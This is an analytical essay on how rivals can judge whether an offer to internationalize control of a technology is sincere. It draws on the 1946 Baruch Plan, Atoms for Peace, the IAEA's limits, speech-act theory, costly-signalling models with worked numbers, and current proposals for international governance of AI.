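# Telling Sincere from Propagandistic Offers to Internationalize Control of a Technology

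## The two atomic offers and the question they raise

An offer to internationalize control of a technology is a proposal to give a body answerable to several states the power to own the facilities, license them, inspect them or punish those who break the rules. Such offers usually come from whoever is ahead. The United States made the best-known one on 14 June 1946, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to a new United Nations commission that an international authority take charge of the dangerous side of atomic energy in every country. The United States would give up its own bombs once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so Soviet leaders had to decide whether the Americans meant it.

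If the Americans meant the offer, a Soviet refusal would throw away perhaps the only chance of avoiding an arms race. If they did not, acceptance would open Soviet mines and laboratories to foreign inspectors and leave the American bombs where they were. A state that leads in a technology can gain from an offer it does not want to carry out. Foreign opinion may turn in its favour, rivals may slow their own work while the talks go on, and the blame for an arms race falls on whoever refuses. Making an offer for these gains is positioning. An offer is sincere if the state making it would carry it out once the rival accepted the stated terms, but a state that is only positioning can give the same speech.

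### The offer of 1946

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and ended the war with a monopoly on atomic weapons. In November the United States, Britain and Canada, which had worked together on the bomb, called for international action to control atomic energy. In December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow. According to the US Department of Energy's history *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets surprised the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, by readily accepting a UN commission on atomic energy. They insisted on one change, that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters.

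That change mattered because of the veto. The Security Council is the UN organ with the main responsibility for peace, and each of its five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, China and the Soviet Union, whose seat Russia now holds) can block any substantive resolution by voting against it. In the General Assembly, every member state has one vote, and most governments of the time stood closer to Washington than to Moscow, so the Soviet Union could expect to lose there, while in the Council it could block substantive resolutions on its own.

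The General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, led a committee to work out what the United States should propose, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led its board of consultants. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of the ideas. The two groups' report of March 1946 called for an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that could make material for a bomb.

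The consultants chose mines and plants because a bomb needs fissile material, which is hard to make and possible to count. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release more neutrons, which can sustain a chain reaction. Less than one percent of natural uranium is fissile uranium-235. Factories raise that share by enrichment. Most power stations need fuel with a few percent uranium-235, while weapons use about 90 percent. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, but every uranium reactor produces some as it runs. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, points out that a country able to build a reactor for electricity could also build one for plutonium. A ban on bombs alone would therefore leave in place most of the industry needed to make them.

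Baruch took over most of the March report, and his main addition was penalties that no state could veto. He opened by telling the delegates they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead", the phrase that gave the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) its title. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a treaty banning atomic weapons first and measures to check compliance afterwards. He also rejected any limit on the veto.

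Neither government changed its position in the next six months. On 31 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and in March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces the talks through the stalemate recorded in the commission's third report, in May 1948, to their end in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb that August.

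Historians and participants explain the failure in three main ways. The first is Soviet secrecy. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and, on this view, would not have let foreign inspectors in on any terms. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the refusal to his wish for a bomb of his own. The second is American design. On this account, officials in Washington wrote terms that kept their country's lead intact until the last stage and that Moscow was bound to refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in the plan, since the Americans would give up little early on and could break off partway with little loss. They also cite the historian Shane Maddock for the harsher view that Baruch intended the plan as propaganda. The third is mutual fear, with neither government trusting the other enough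 to go first. Gromyko came close to this view forty years later. In a passage that the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reproduces, he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb, and he added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up the American one.

None of the three settles whether the offer was sincere. The United States might have meant it and faced a rival that would have refused any offer. Or it might never have intended to deliver, and the Soviet refusal spared it from having to. Zaidi and Dafoe regard the failure as "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and they warn that the episode is a single observation and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise readers to draw lessons less from the outcome than from how officials formed their beliefs and devised their strategy along the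 way. That advice also suits anyone judging an offer, who usually has to decide before there is an outcome.

### The offer of 1953

When Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace on 8 December 1953, the United States was in a different position. He told the UN General Assembly that the country had carried out forty-two test explosions and that its stockpile grew daily, but also that its monopoly had ended several years before. He asked the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, to give some uranium and fissile material from their stocks to an agency under the UN (Eisenhower, 1953, *Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Speech*). The agency would guard the material and distribute it for farming, medicine and electricity generation. The first contributions would be small. Eisenhower considered it a great virtue that governments could start without first agreeing on a complete system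 of worldwide inspection and control.

Eisenhower asked for much less than Baruch had, and offered much less. Under the 1946 plan, the Soviet Union would have renounced a bomb it did not yet have, and the United States would eventually have given up its arsenal. Under the 1953 plan, both would keep their arsenals, minus whatever they chose to contribute. Owning the world's uranium was also no longer a sound idea, since prospectors had found the ore to be far more common than the experts of 1946 believed.

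Summerscales writes that the Soviet government rejected Atoms for Peace as an American propaganda tool. The proposal still led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the Soviet Union joined. Eighty-two states took part in the conference that settled the agency's founding Statute, and seventy signed it on 26 October 1956 (Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957). The Statute came into force on 29 July 1957, and the IAEA has worked from Vienna ever since. The arms race continued, and by Zaidi and Dafoe's count the number of atomic and hydrogen bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

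### What the IAEA can and cannot do

The IAEA's Statute (1956) requires the agency to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that the help it gives does not further any military purpose. The second duty led to safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field, at over 1,300 sites. Inspectors work under an agreement with each state, and they can learn less where the agreement gives them fewer powers. The IAEA acknowledged in 2025 that it could no longer draw any conclusion for some states that still have an outdated version of the agreement meant for countries with little nuclear material.

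When inspectors find a problem, the agency can declare a state in breach of its obligations and report it to the Security Council. It cannot force its way into a building or punish a government that refuses to cooperate. Iran shows these limits. The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and on 9 September 2026 it reported the country to the Council for the first time in twenty years, with 23 of its 35 members in favor. Sanctions could follow, but Iran's allies Russia and China can each veto them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged ones. The agency cannot verify what has become of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Its director,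 Rafael Grossi, has warned that this is enough for as many as ten bombs.

The authority the Americans proposed in 1946 would have owned the enrichment plants. People who call for an agency like the IAEA today are invoking the weaker of the two models.

### Why the question has returned

The leaders in artificial intelligence have begun to make offers of their own. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for global cooperation on safety standards. A day earlier, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). China had led the founding of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres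 urged states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). At the end of November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, had also called for the companies to agree on limits to superintelligence.

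Nuclear technology is the usual precedent for international control of AI. An "IAEA for AI" would be an international body that inspects or licenses the most capable AI systems, loosely modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, including nuclear weapons, and must now do the same for AI. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks such a body is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

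Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which the comparison fails. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, while AI is harder to verify and already in wide commercial use. States controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, whereas private companies do most of the work on AI. The last difference matters for judging sincerity. Truman's government could have handed over American bombs. A company that calls for an international agency is asking for something only governments can create, so it may never have to show what it would do if one were created.

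### The signs

Observers can look at four things to judge whether an offer is sincere. The first is its terms, including what each side must give up and in what order, and whether a rival that wanted agreement could have accepted them. The second is what the offerer keeps building while the offer stands and what its officials tell one another in private. The United States kept expanding its arsenal throughout the 1946 talks, which could mean bad faith or insurance against failure. The third is the money, material and authority that the offerer commits after the speech. Atoms for Peace left more to examine here than the Baruch Plan because it led to an agency. The fourth is how the offerer responds if the rival accepts the offer in full or in part, as with a counteroffer. This evidence comes closest to what sincerity means, but it is often missing because the rival refuses outright, as the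 Soviet Union did in 1946.

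## What makes an offer sincere

A government that offers to internationalize control of a technology promises to hand over its plants, admit inspectors or destroy its weapons if its rival does certain things too. Whether the offer is sincere depends on what the government would do if the rival accepted. Rivals often refuse, so observers usually have to judge what the government would have done if the offer had been accepted.

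### Promises and intentions

The philosopher John Searle set out rules for promising as part of a theory of speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as warning or giving orders. According to Sacramento State's *What is a Speech Act by John Searle*, the hearer must want the speaker to do what is promised, and it must not be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. The speaker must also intend to do it, which Searle called the sincerity rule. Making the promise then obligates the speaker to keep it.

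A promise can break one of these rules and keep the others. For example, a state that offers to close a plant it was about to scrap gives its rival nothing new, but it does intend to close the plant. A state that offers joint inspections to a rival that wants no inspectors has chosen its offer badly but may still be sincere.

Searle later loosened the sincerity rule to allow for insincere promises. The speaker need only intend his words to make him responsible for intending the act, so a person who promises in bad faith has still promised. *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?* argues that there is no promise without the intention to do the act. Searle's version is more useful for offers between states, because a government that never meant its offer has still put terms on the record, and its rival can accept them and demand that the government honor them.

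Someone can also intend to do something that they are unlikely to do. Marsili (2016), in *Lying by Promising*, gives the example of a mechanic who promises to repair a car by next week. He intends to do his best, but believes the damage is so serious that he will almost certainly fail. Marsili classes the promise as a lie, because anyone who promises to do something also asserts that it will happen. The native English speakers Marsili surveyed also judged such promises to be lies. A president who offers to hand over the country's plants, and wants to do it, but expects the legislature to stop it, is in the mechanic's position. The president's good intentions are little comfort to a rival that has already opened its laboratories. This is a reason to define an offer's sincerity by what the offering country would do, and to treat its leaders' intentions as evidence of what it would do.

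Courts face a similar problem in cases of promissory fraud, where one party accuses another of making a promise it never planned to keep. A broken promise does not prove fraud, because the person who made it may have intended to perform and later changed her mind (Klass and Ayres 2004, *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*). The accuser needs facts showing that the other side had no intention of performing when it made the promise, as Madnick (2026) advises litigators in *The promise is the lie*. Governments also change their minds, after an election or a border crisis for example, so a judgment that an offer is sincere should specify the date it applies to.

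Nobody can observe a government's intentions directly, so others have to infer them from outward signs, some of which are better evidence than others. Judges have long faced the same problem with individuals. Ayres and Klass cite Lord Bowen, an English judge, who held that what a man has in mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* recounts how the political scientist's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) separated signals that a state can send "on the cheap" from indices, which require sacrifice or go deep into the state's makeup. A speech proposing international control is weak evidence of sincerity unless the state also makes some sacrifice.

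### Misleading without lying

The political scientist John Mearsheimer, in *Why Leaders Lie*, defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows or suspects to be false and hopes others will believe. He expected to find many lies between governments but had to work hard to find any. Evidence of states bluffing each other in negotiations was especially scarce.

A government can mislead with an offer in which every sentence is true, so this finding is less reassuring than it looks. The government can advertise the generous parts and say little about a clause that the rival cannot accept. Mearsheimer calls the first spinning and the second concealment, and counts neither as lying. According to the United States Studies Centre's *What lies beneath*, he concedes that lying between governments would be relatively common if the word covered both.

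One of Mearsheimer's cases involves something like an insincere offer. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush and other officials said they were still open to settling the dispute with Saddam Hussein peacefully, but Mearsheimer writes that they had already decided on war. If so, no Iraqi concession would have brought a peaceful settlement.

A government that calls its terms final while privately ready to settle for less can still be making a sincere offer, because it would carry out the terms it stated. It is bluffing in the way buyers and sellers of houses routinely do when they lie about their reservation price, the point at which they would walk away. VPM's *Excerpt* (2011) from Mearsheimer's book explains why hardly anyone blames them. According to Nogee (1960), in *The diplomacy of disarmament*, the American demand in 1946 that no state be able to veto punishment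 may have been a bargaining point of this kind, though the United States never offered to drop it.

### What sincerity does not require

A sincere offer need not be fair. An employer who offers a miserable wage will usually pay it to anyone who takes the job. The difference between an unfair offer and an insincere one matters to a rival deciding how to reply, because the rival can respond to unfair terms by proposing better ones, but doing so is useless if the offerer would not keep any terms.

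An offer can be sincere even if the rival is unlikely to accept it. A government can misread what the other side wants, or make the offer knowing that the other side will refuse.

An offer's sincerity also does not depend on good motives. Mearsheimer argues that when leaders lie to other countries or to their own people, they usually do so for what they believe is the good of their country. He approves of one such lie, Franklin Roosevelt's false account of a German attack on an American destroyer in 1941, which Roosevelt told to bring the United States into the war against Nazi Germany. A government might likewise try to calm a crisis by making an offer it would never honour. Another might offer to give up a weapon because it wants to ruin the company that makes it, and then keep its promise.

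Many people also think an offer can't be sincere if it serves the interests of the side making it. The most common argument against offers from whoever is ahead in the technology rests on this belief, which needs a longer answer.

Sincere people can also be wrong about the facts. The American planners of March 1946 wanted the international authority to hand out "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such fuel is not technically possible, but that people at the time believed it was.

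### Five kinds of offer

Suppose a country, Norland, is years ahead of its rival, Sudmark, in building machines that can make any virus from its genetic code. Norland proposes that an international agency own all such machines. The same proposal could come about in at least five ways.

Norland may sincerely be offering terms that Sudmark can accept. Its generals fear an accident more than they value their lead, and they would hand over Norland's machines in the same month that Sudmark hands over its own.

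An offer can be sincere even if its terms are one-sided. Suppose Norland offers to give up its machines in ten years if Sudmark gives up its own at once. Norland would keep to the schedule, but Sudmark refuses because it does not want to spend ten years defenceless.

Some of Norland's officials may be sincere about the offer while others are not. The foreign minister wrote the proposal and hopes for a treaty. The defence minister signed it believing that Sudmark would refuse, and if Sudmark accepted, the defence minister would fight the transfer of every machine.

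Norland may make the offer as propaganda and still carry it out if Sudmark accepts. For example, the president faces an election, voters are frightened of plagues, and nobody in the palace has planned for what happens after the speech. Sudmark accepts the next morning. Backing out would now hurt the president more than going ahead, so Norland hands over the machines.

Or Norland may make the offer so that Sudmark will refuse it. It demands that inspectors have unrestricted access to Sudmark's military bases, which Sudmark has never allowed. When Sudmark unexpectedly agrees, Norland says its parliament needs two years to study the matter and adds a further condition.

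Norland's election offer is both positioning and sincere, because Norland wanted the votes whatever Sudmark replied but would deliver if Sudmark accepted. Under Searle's original rule, the president's promise was insincere because it came with no intention to perform. Klass and Ayres ask a similar question in law, whether someone can commit promissory fraud without breaking the contract. Defining sincerity by what the offerer would do oddly makes some offers sincere that most people would call cynical. It is still the better definition for a rival deciding whether to accept, because a rival that refused the president's offer would lose a real agreement.

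Offers made to be refused have a long history in disarmament talks. Nogee wrote in 1960 that every Soviet or Western plan since the war had included at least one feature the other side could not accept, which Nogee called the joker. The side that proposed it could then accuse the other of opposing disarmament altogether. Nogee thought the pattern was clearer in Soviet proposals than in Western ones. When a joker was no longer useful, the negotiators replaced it with another, so the two sides could seem to draw closer for years without agreeing.

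But an unacceptable clause does not prove that the offerer wanted a refusal. In the Norland example, Sudmark cannot accept the ten-year schedule, yet Norland's offer is sincere. Nogee allows that negotiators may have intended some jokers as bargaining points, while others were left over from disputes inside the government that had not been fully settled.

### When officials disagree

If the foreign minister wants the treaty and the defence minister does not, it is unclear what "Norland intends" could mean. Philosophers have the same problem with groups in general. Some treat a group's belief as the sum of its members' beliefs, but then they must say how many members have to agree. According to *Group Assertions and Group Lies* (Marsili, 2023), most philosophers now think a group forms its belief collectively, for instance when its members agree to accept something as true.

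An example on the Oxford University Press blog shows the problem with that second view. In it, the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all believe that smoking is addictive and harmful, but for financial reasons they jointly accept the opposite as the company's official position and advertise it. If joint acceptance were belief, the company would be stating what it believes, but it is plainly lying. Likewise, if a cabinet's vote to adopt an offer made it sincere, no official offer could be insincere.

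We can judge whether a group's offer is sincere by working out whose cooperation it would need to carry the offer out and what those people would do, without settling what the group believes. If Norland's president and defence minister disagree, the offer is still sincere if the president would overrule the minister, but not if the minister controls the machines and could stall until the president left office. A divided government can therefore make a sincere offer, provided that the people who could block it would let it go ahead.

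The sincerity of the delegate who presents an offer may matter little. Delegates speak for a government because it has authorized them to, so a delegate can sincerely present an offer that the cabinet does not mean. People far from the negotiations, such as legislators, may matter more. Nogee saw no need to challenge the sincerity of the Baruch Plan, but doubted that Congress would have gone along if the Russians had accepted it.

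Officials with weak preferences can also decide the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the American supporters of international control in the 1940s as ranging from idealists to cynics. A minority were what they call realists, who put national power first. The realists held some of the most influential posts, but they supported control mildly at best and dropped it quickly as circumstances changed. An offer that depends on such people can be sincere when a government makes it and still lapse within months.

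Sometimes ratification would depend on a vote that might go either way, so the sensible answer to what the government would do is a probability. Marsili similarly holds that a group lies if it is more confident that its statement is false than that it is true. Suppose Norland's ministers privately think parliament would probably reject the transfer, but they present the offer as firm. On that account they are misleading Sudmark, even if all of them want the treaty.

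### Expecting a refusal

A government may make an offer it is sure the rival will reject. Marsili's account of group promises includes a similar, invented case. Students demand that a university faculty stop taking money from a company caught up in a scandal. The professors believe the company is about to cut its donations anyway. They agree among themselves to take any money that does come, then solemnly pledge never to accept it. Their pledge is insincere, even though they expect never to have to keep it, because they plan to break it if the money arrives.

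An offer is sincere if the government making it would carry it out once the rival accepted. This holds even if the government expects the rival to refuse, because sincerity depends on what the government itself would do.

The forecast still has some value as evidence. Officials who are sure the rival will refuse have little reason to plan a handover, talk to legislators or warn the army, and without that work they are less likely to deliver if the rival accepts. A sincere offer can therefore slowly become one the government could not honour.

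The Soviet counterproposal of June 1946 shows how little we can conclude about an offer's sincerity from whether the proposer expects it to be accepted. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that Moscow did not expect the Americans to accept the proposal and made it for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American bomb programme. All of that could be true of a sincere offer. The stronger evidence of insincerity is that Gromyko was later certain Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb, which the proposal would have required.

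### The argument from self-interest

People who distrust an offer from a leading state or company often point out that it would benefit the offerer. Their argument has the following steps.

1. Norland would gain from this offer.
2. A state that gains from an offer will make it whether or not it intends to carry it out.
3. So the offer is no sign that Norland intends to carry it out.
4. So Norland does not intend to carry it out.

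The word "gain" is ambiguous here. Norland could gain from making the offer, through applause abroad or votes at home, or from the agreement itself, through a world with fewer dangerous machines. The second step holds only for the first kind of gain. If Norland benefits only when the agency exists and works, it has a reason to carry the offer out. Its self-interest is then evidence of sincerity, and an offer that would leave Norland worse off should arouse more suspicion.

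Even if Norland would gain from the speech alone, the fourth step does not follow from the third. Suppose an observer thought beforehand that there was a 40 percent chance Norland would accept international control. If Norland would make the same speech whether or not it would accept control, the speech is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 40 percent rather than fall to zero.

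Self-interest can be evidence that an offer is sincere. Nogee judged that the Baruch Plan would have served American interests well if the Soviet Union had accepted it. The plan would have permanently barred the Soviets from the research needed to build a bomb, while the Americans would have kept the knowledge of how to make one. The American government therefore had good reason to want the treaty.

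A narrower suspicion survives these objections. An agreement can bring the offerer its gains early and its costs late. Norland might want Sudmark to give up its machines in the first year, then find an excuse to keep its own when its turn came in the tenth. Its interest in the agreement would be real, but would last only until then. Sudmark should therefore check whether Norland would still gain by continuing after Sudmark had given up everything asked of it.

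## Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose Norland's president goes to the United Nations and offers to hand every gene machine to an international agency. A president who wanted only applause would give the same speech as one who meant it, because it takes equally little effort from either. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk.

Norland cannot solve the problem by choosing better words. If only sincere offerers used a phrase such as "without reservation", rivals would learn to trust it. Insincere offerers would then adopt it to gain trust without having to give anything up, and they would soon use it as often as sincere offerers do.

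Cheap talk can still carry some information, especially when several issues are under negotiation. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites a result by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh that cheap talk about several issues can inform the listener where talk about one issue could not. If Norland says that early inspections matter more to it than commercial secrecy, for example, it reveals its priorities and weakens its bargaining position on secrecy. A general declaration in favour of international control doesn't reveal how Norland ranks these issues.

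In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Words alone cannot show that a state is trustworthy, but if this condition holds, a risky or expensive act can. Kydd thinks Mikhail Gorbachev used such acts at the end of the Cold War. They are called costly signals, and they work because a state making a sincere offer finds them worth the risk or expense, while one making an insincere offer does not.

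### What a sincere offerer will pay

Suppose Norland can back its speech with an act, such as shutting down a tenth of its machines before the talks begin. Norland loses *c* by acting and gains *G* from the publicity, whether or not it is sincere. An agreement is worth *B* to a sincere Norland and nothing to an insincere one. Sudmark accepts with probability *q*. If Norland does nothing, its payoff is zero.

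An insincere Norland that shuts down the machines ends up with *G* − *c*, so it will not bother if *c* is greater than *G*. A sincere Norland ends up with *G* − *c* + *qB*, because it also has a chance of an agreement it wants. It will go ahead as long as *c* is no more than *G* + *qB*. The act therefore separates the two when

*G* < *c* ≤ *G* + *qB*.

Suppose the publicity is worth 2, the agreement is worth 10 and the chance of acceptance is 0.3. A sincere Norland will then accept a cost of up to 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5, and an insincere one will accept no more than 2. Sudmark can therefore distinguish them by a signal that costs more than 2 and at most 5. At a cost of 4, the sincere Norland can expect a net gain of 1 and the insincere one a net loss of 2. A speech costs about 0, so both will make it. At a cost of 6, neither will act, so Sudmark learns nothing.

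The gap between the two limits is *qB*, which shrinks as acceptance becomes less likely. If Sudmark has only a 10 percent chance of accepting, the useful costs run from 2 to 3. If it is certain to refuse, no cost is useful. A sincere offerer that expects a refusal has no reason to spend more than the publicity is worth, and an insincere one would spend that much too. This makes it hard to judge offers between bitter rivals, who expect each other to refuse.

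The difficulty eases if the same act hurts an insincere offerer more than a sincere one. A Norland that wants its machines for war loses more by shutting some down than a Norland that would be glad to be rid of them. Suppose the warlike Norland loses 4 from the shutdown, the willing one loses 1, and the publicity is worth 2 to either. Even if Sudmark is certain to refuse, the willing Norland gains overall by shutting machines down, while the warlike one loses. An observer should therefore ask how much a sacrifice would hurt a government that did not mean its offer, which may be very different from its price in money.

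The simple model also leaves out what an insincere Norland could gain from acceptance by taking Sudmark's early concessions and then backing out. If those concessions are worth 4 to it, it will bear a signaling cost of up to 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2, so only signals costing between 3.2 and 5 still distinguish a sincere Norland from an insincere one. If they are worth 12, it will bear a cost of up to 5.6, which is more than a sincere Norland would, so no signal cost separates the two.

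*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, applies this argument to a state that expects a decisive military advantage. Such a state wants to avoid an attack while it is still vulnerable, whether its plans are peaceful or aggressive. The aggressive state has more to gain from being left alone, so it will make any sacrifice the peaceful one makes, then wait. The paper adds that intentions can change once overwhelming power comes within reach, so even an honest signal can go out of date.

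### How far a signal should move an observer

Real signals rarely sort offerers this cleanly. Some sincere governments balk at the price, and some insincere ones pay it because they misjudge the publicity or value it more. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change an observer should make. If *S* is the event that the offerer is sincere and *E* is the signal, then

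P(*S* given *E*) = P(*E* given *S*) × P(*S*) ÷ P(*E*).

Suppose an observer initially expects 30 of every 100 offerers to be sincere. Suppose also that 80 percent of sincere offerers would shut down some machines as a signal, and 20 percent of insincere ones would. Then 24 sincere offerers and 14 insincere ones send the signal. Seeing it raises the observer's estimate that an offerer is sincere from 30 percent to 24 out of 38, or about 63 percent.

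A speech that 90 percent of both groups would give leaves the estimate at 30 percent, since 27 of the 90 speakers are sincere.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on the ratio between the rates at which sincere and insincere offerers would produce it. In the shutdown example the ratio is four to one. An act that only 8 percent of sincere offerers and 2 percent of insincere ones would take has the same ratio, so it should shift an observer's estimate just as much, although it is ten times rarer. A second signal with this ratio would raise the estimate from 63 to 87 percent if it were independent of the first. Two gestures by the same foreign minister against the same defence minister's wishes would be far from independent.

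Not shutting down machines is also evidence. Of the hundred offerers, 6 sincere ones and 56 insincere ones shut down none. An observer who sees an offerer pass up the chance should therefore lower the estimated probability that it is sincere from 30 to about 10 percent. This holds only if the offerer had a real chance to do so and could have borne the loss.

Whether 63 percent is enough for Sudmark to accept depends on what it stands to lose. If it would gain 10 from a genuine agreement and lose 10 from a betrayal, it should accept at anything above 50 percent. If it would lose 30 from a betrayal, it needs 75 percent, so the same signal is not enough. Norland can then send a stronger signal or change the terms so that a betrayal would do less harm.

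### Four ways to pay

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a state can make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands, and *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) starts from this history. The political scientist James Fearon later distinguished tying hands from sinking costs in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders tie their hands, he argued, when they create audience costs, the punishment they would suffer from their own public if they did not follow through. They sink costs when they spend money or effort at the outset that they cannot recover, for example by mobilizing troops.

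Tying hands is appealing as a signal because a sincere offerer never incurs the penalty for breaking its word. But an insincere offerer incurs it only if the rival accepts and tests the offer, so a penalty deters it less the more confident it is of a refusal. In the Norland example, where acceptance has a probability of 0.3, the penalty would have to exceed 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.7, to outweigh the publicity. If the probability were 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed 20.

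A heavy penalty for backing out can also change what the offerer does. The Norland president made an offer to win an election and accidentally tied the country's hands, because withdrawing the offer would have been too damaging.

Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in when the state incurs them and whether they depend on what it does later. These two distinctions give four combinations, and Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls the other two installment costs and reducible costs. A state incurs installment costs in the future whatever it does. For example, a country that builds a nuclear base abroad sinks the cost of construction and then pays installments to guard and maintain it. A state incurs reducible costs immediately but can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's example, which concerns a threat, a country spends money on bomb shelters now, and they reduce its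 losses if it goes to war as it said it would.

For an offer of international control, a reducible cost would work like a deposit. Suppose Norland places money with a neutral bank and gets it back only if it carries out the agreement. An insincere Norland will still refuse to pay more than 2, since it will never get the money back. A sincere Norland has a 30 percent chance of recovering the money, so it can afford a deposit of up to 5 ÷ 0.7, or about 7.1. The range of useful costs grows from 3 units to about 5 at no extra expense to a sincere state. Patell and Guest consider such escrow arrangements among the more promising signals, but note that governments have little experience with them and that the sums might have to be enormous.

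*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four kinds to AI and gives examples of each.

| Kind of cost | When the state or company pays | Whether later conduct changes the bill | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
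| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Installment | Later, often over years | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, it recovers the cost over time by keeping its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Most real acts mix several kinds of signal. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that an international institution can influence states either as a commitment, which ties hands, or as a signal, which sinks costs. A state that founds an agency and pays for its headquarters has sunk money. If it also admits the agency's inspectors, it has made later cheating harder for itself.

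Tying hands depends on an audience that will object if the promise is broken. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments might object more, but a state that had become powerful enough could ignore them. A speech at the United Nations is therefore still close to cheap talk unless somebody could make the speaker regret breaking the promise.

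Jervis distinguishes signals from indices, which are behaviour that observers take as evidence in itself. This distinction does not match the one between cheap talk and costly signals. Jervis saw Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 as a signal that could have been a bluff.

In March 1972, during the talks on limiting nuclear arms, Richard Nixon and his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, were trying to work out whether the Soviet side was serious. Smith reported that the Soviet delegates were drinking less and keeping more normal hours, according to the White House record quoted in *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021). This was a useful index because nobody in Moscow had meant it as a message to the Americans. An index loses its value once the other side learns that someone is watching it, because delegates who know their drinking is being watched can drink less on purpose.

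### Reassurance in the laboratory

Kydd's theory predicts that two states that both want peace can always find a way to prove it, however little they trust each other at first. Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer disagree, because they think a state can never be confident of another's intentions and has to prepare for the worst. They argue that any gesture safe enough for a frightened state to risk is also safe enough for a hostile one to fake.

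In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the theory with a game that Kydd designed. Two states each choose whether to cooperate or defect, first in a trial round and then in a main round. Each state is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. A state of either type gets 0 if both defect and −1 if it cooperates while the other defects. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates, and these two payoffs are swapped for a hostile state.

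Suppose each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, and the stakes in the trial round are *a* times those in the main round. Benign states plan to cooperate in the trial, and then to cooperate in the main round only if their partner cooperated in the trial.

A hostile state can defect at once and gain 2*a*/3 on average. Or it can pretend to be benign, losing *a*/3 on average in the trial and gaining 2/3 on average by cheating in the main round. Pretending is the better choice only if *a* is below 2/3.

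A benign state that cooperates in the trial breaks even there on average and expects 2/3 from the main round. If it defects, it gets *a*/3 and then nothing. It should therefore cooperate as long as *a* is below 2.

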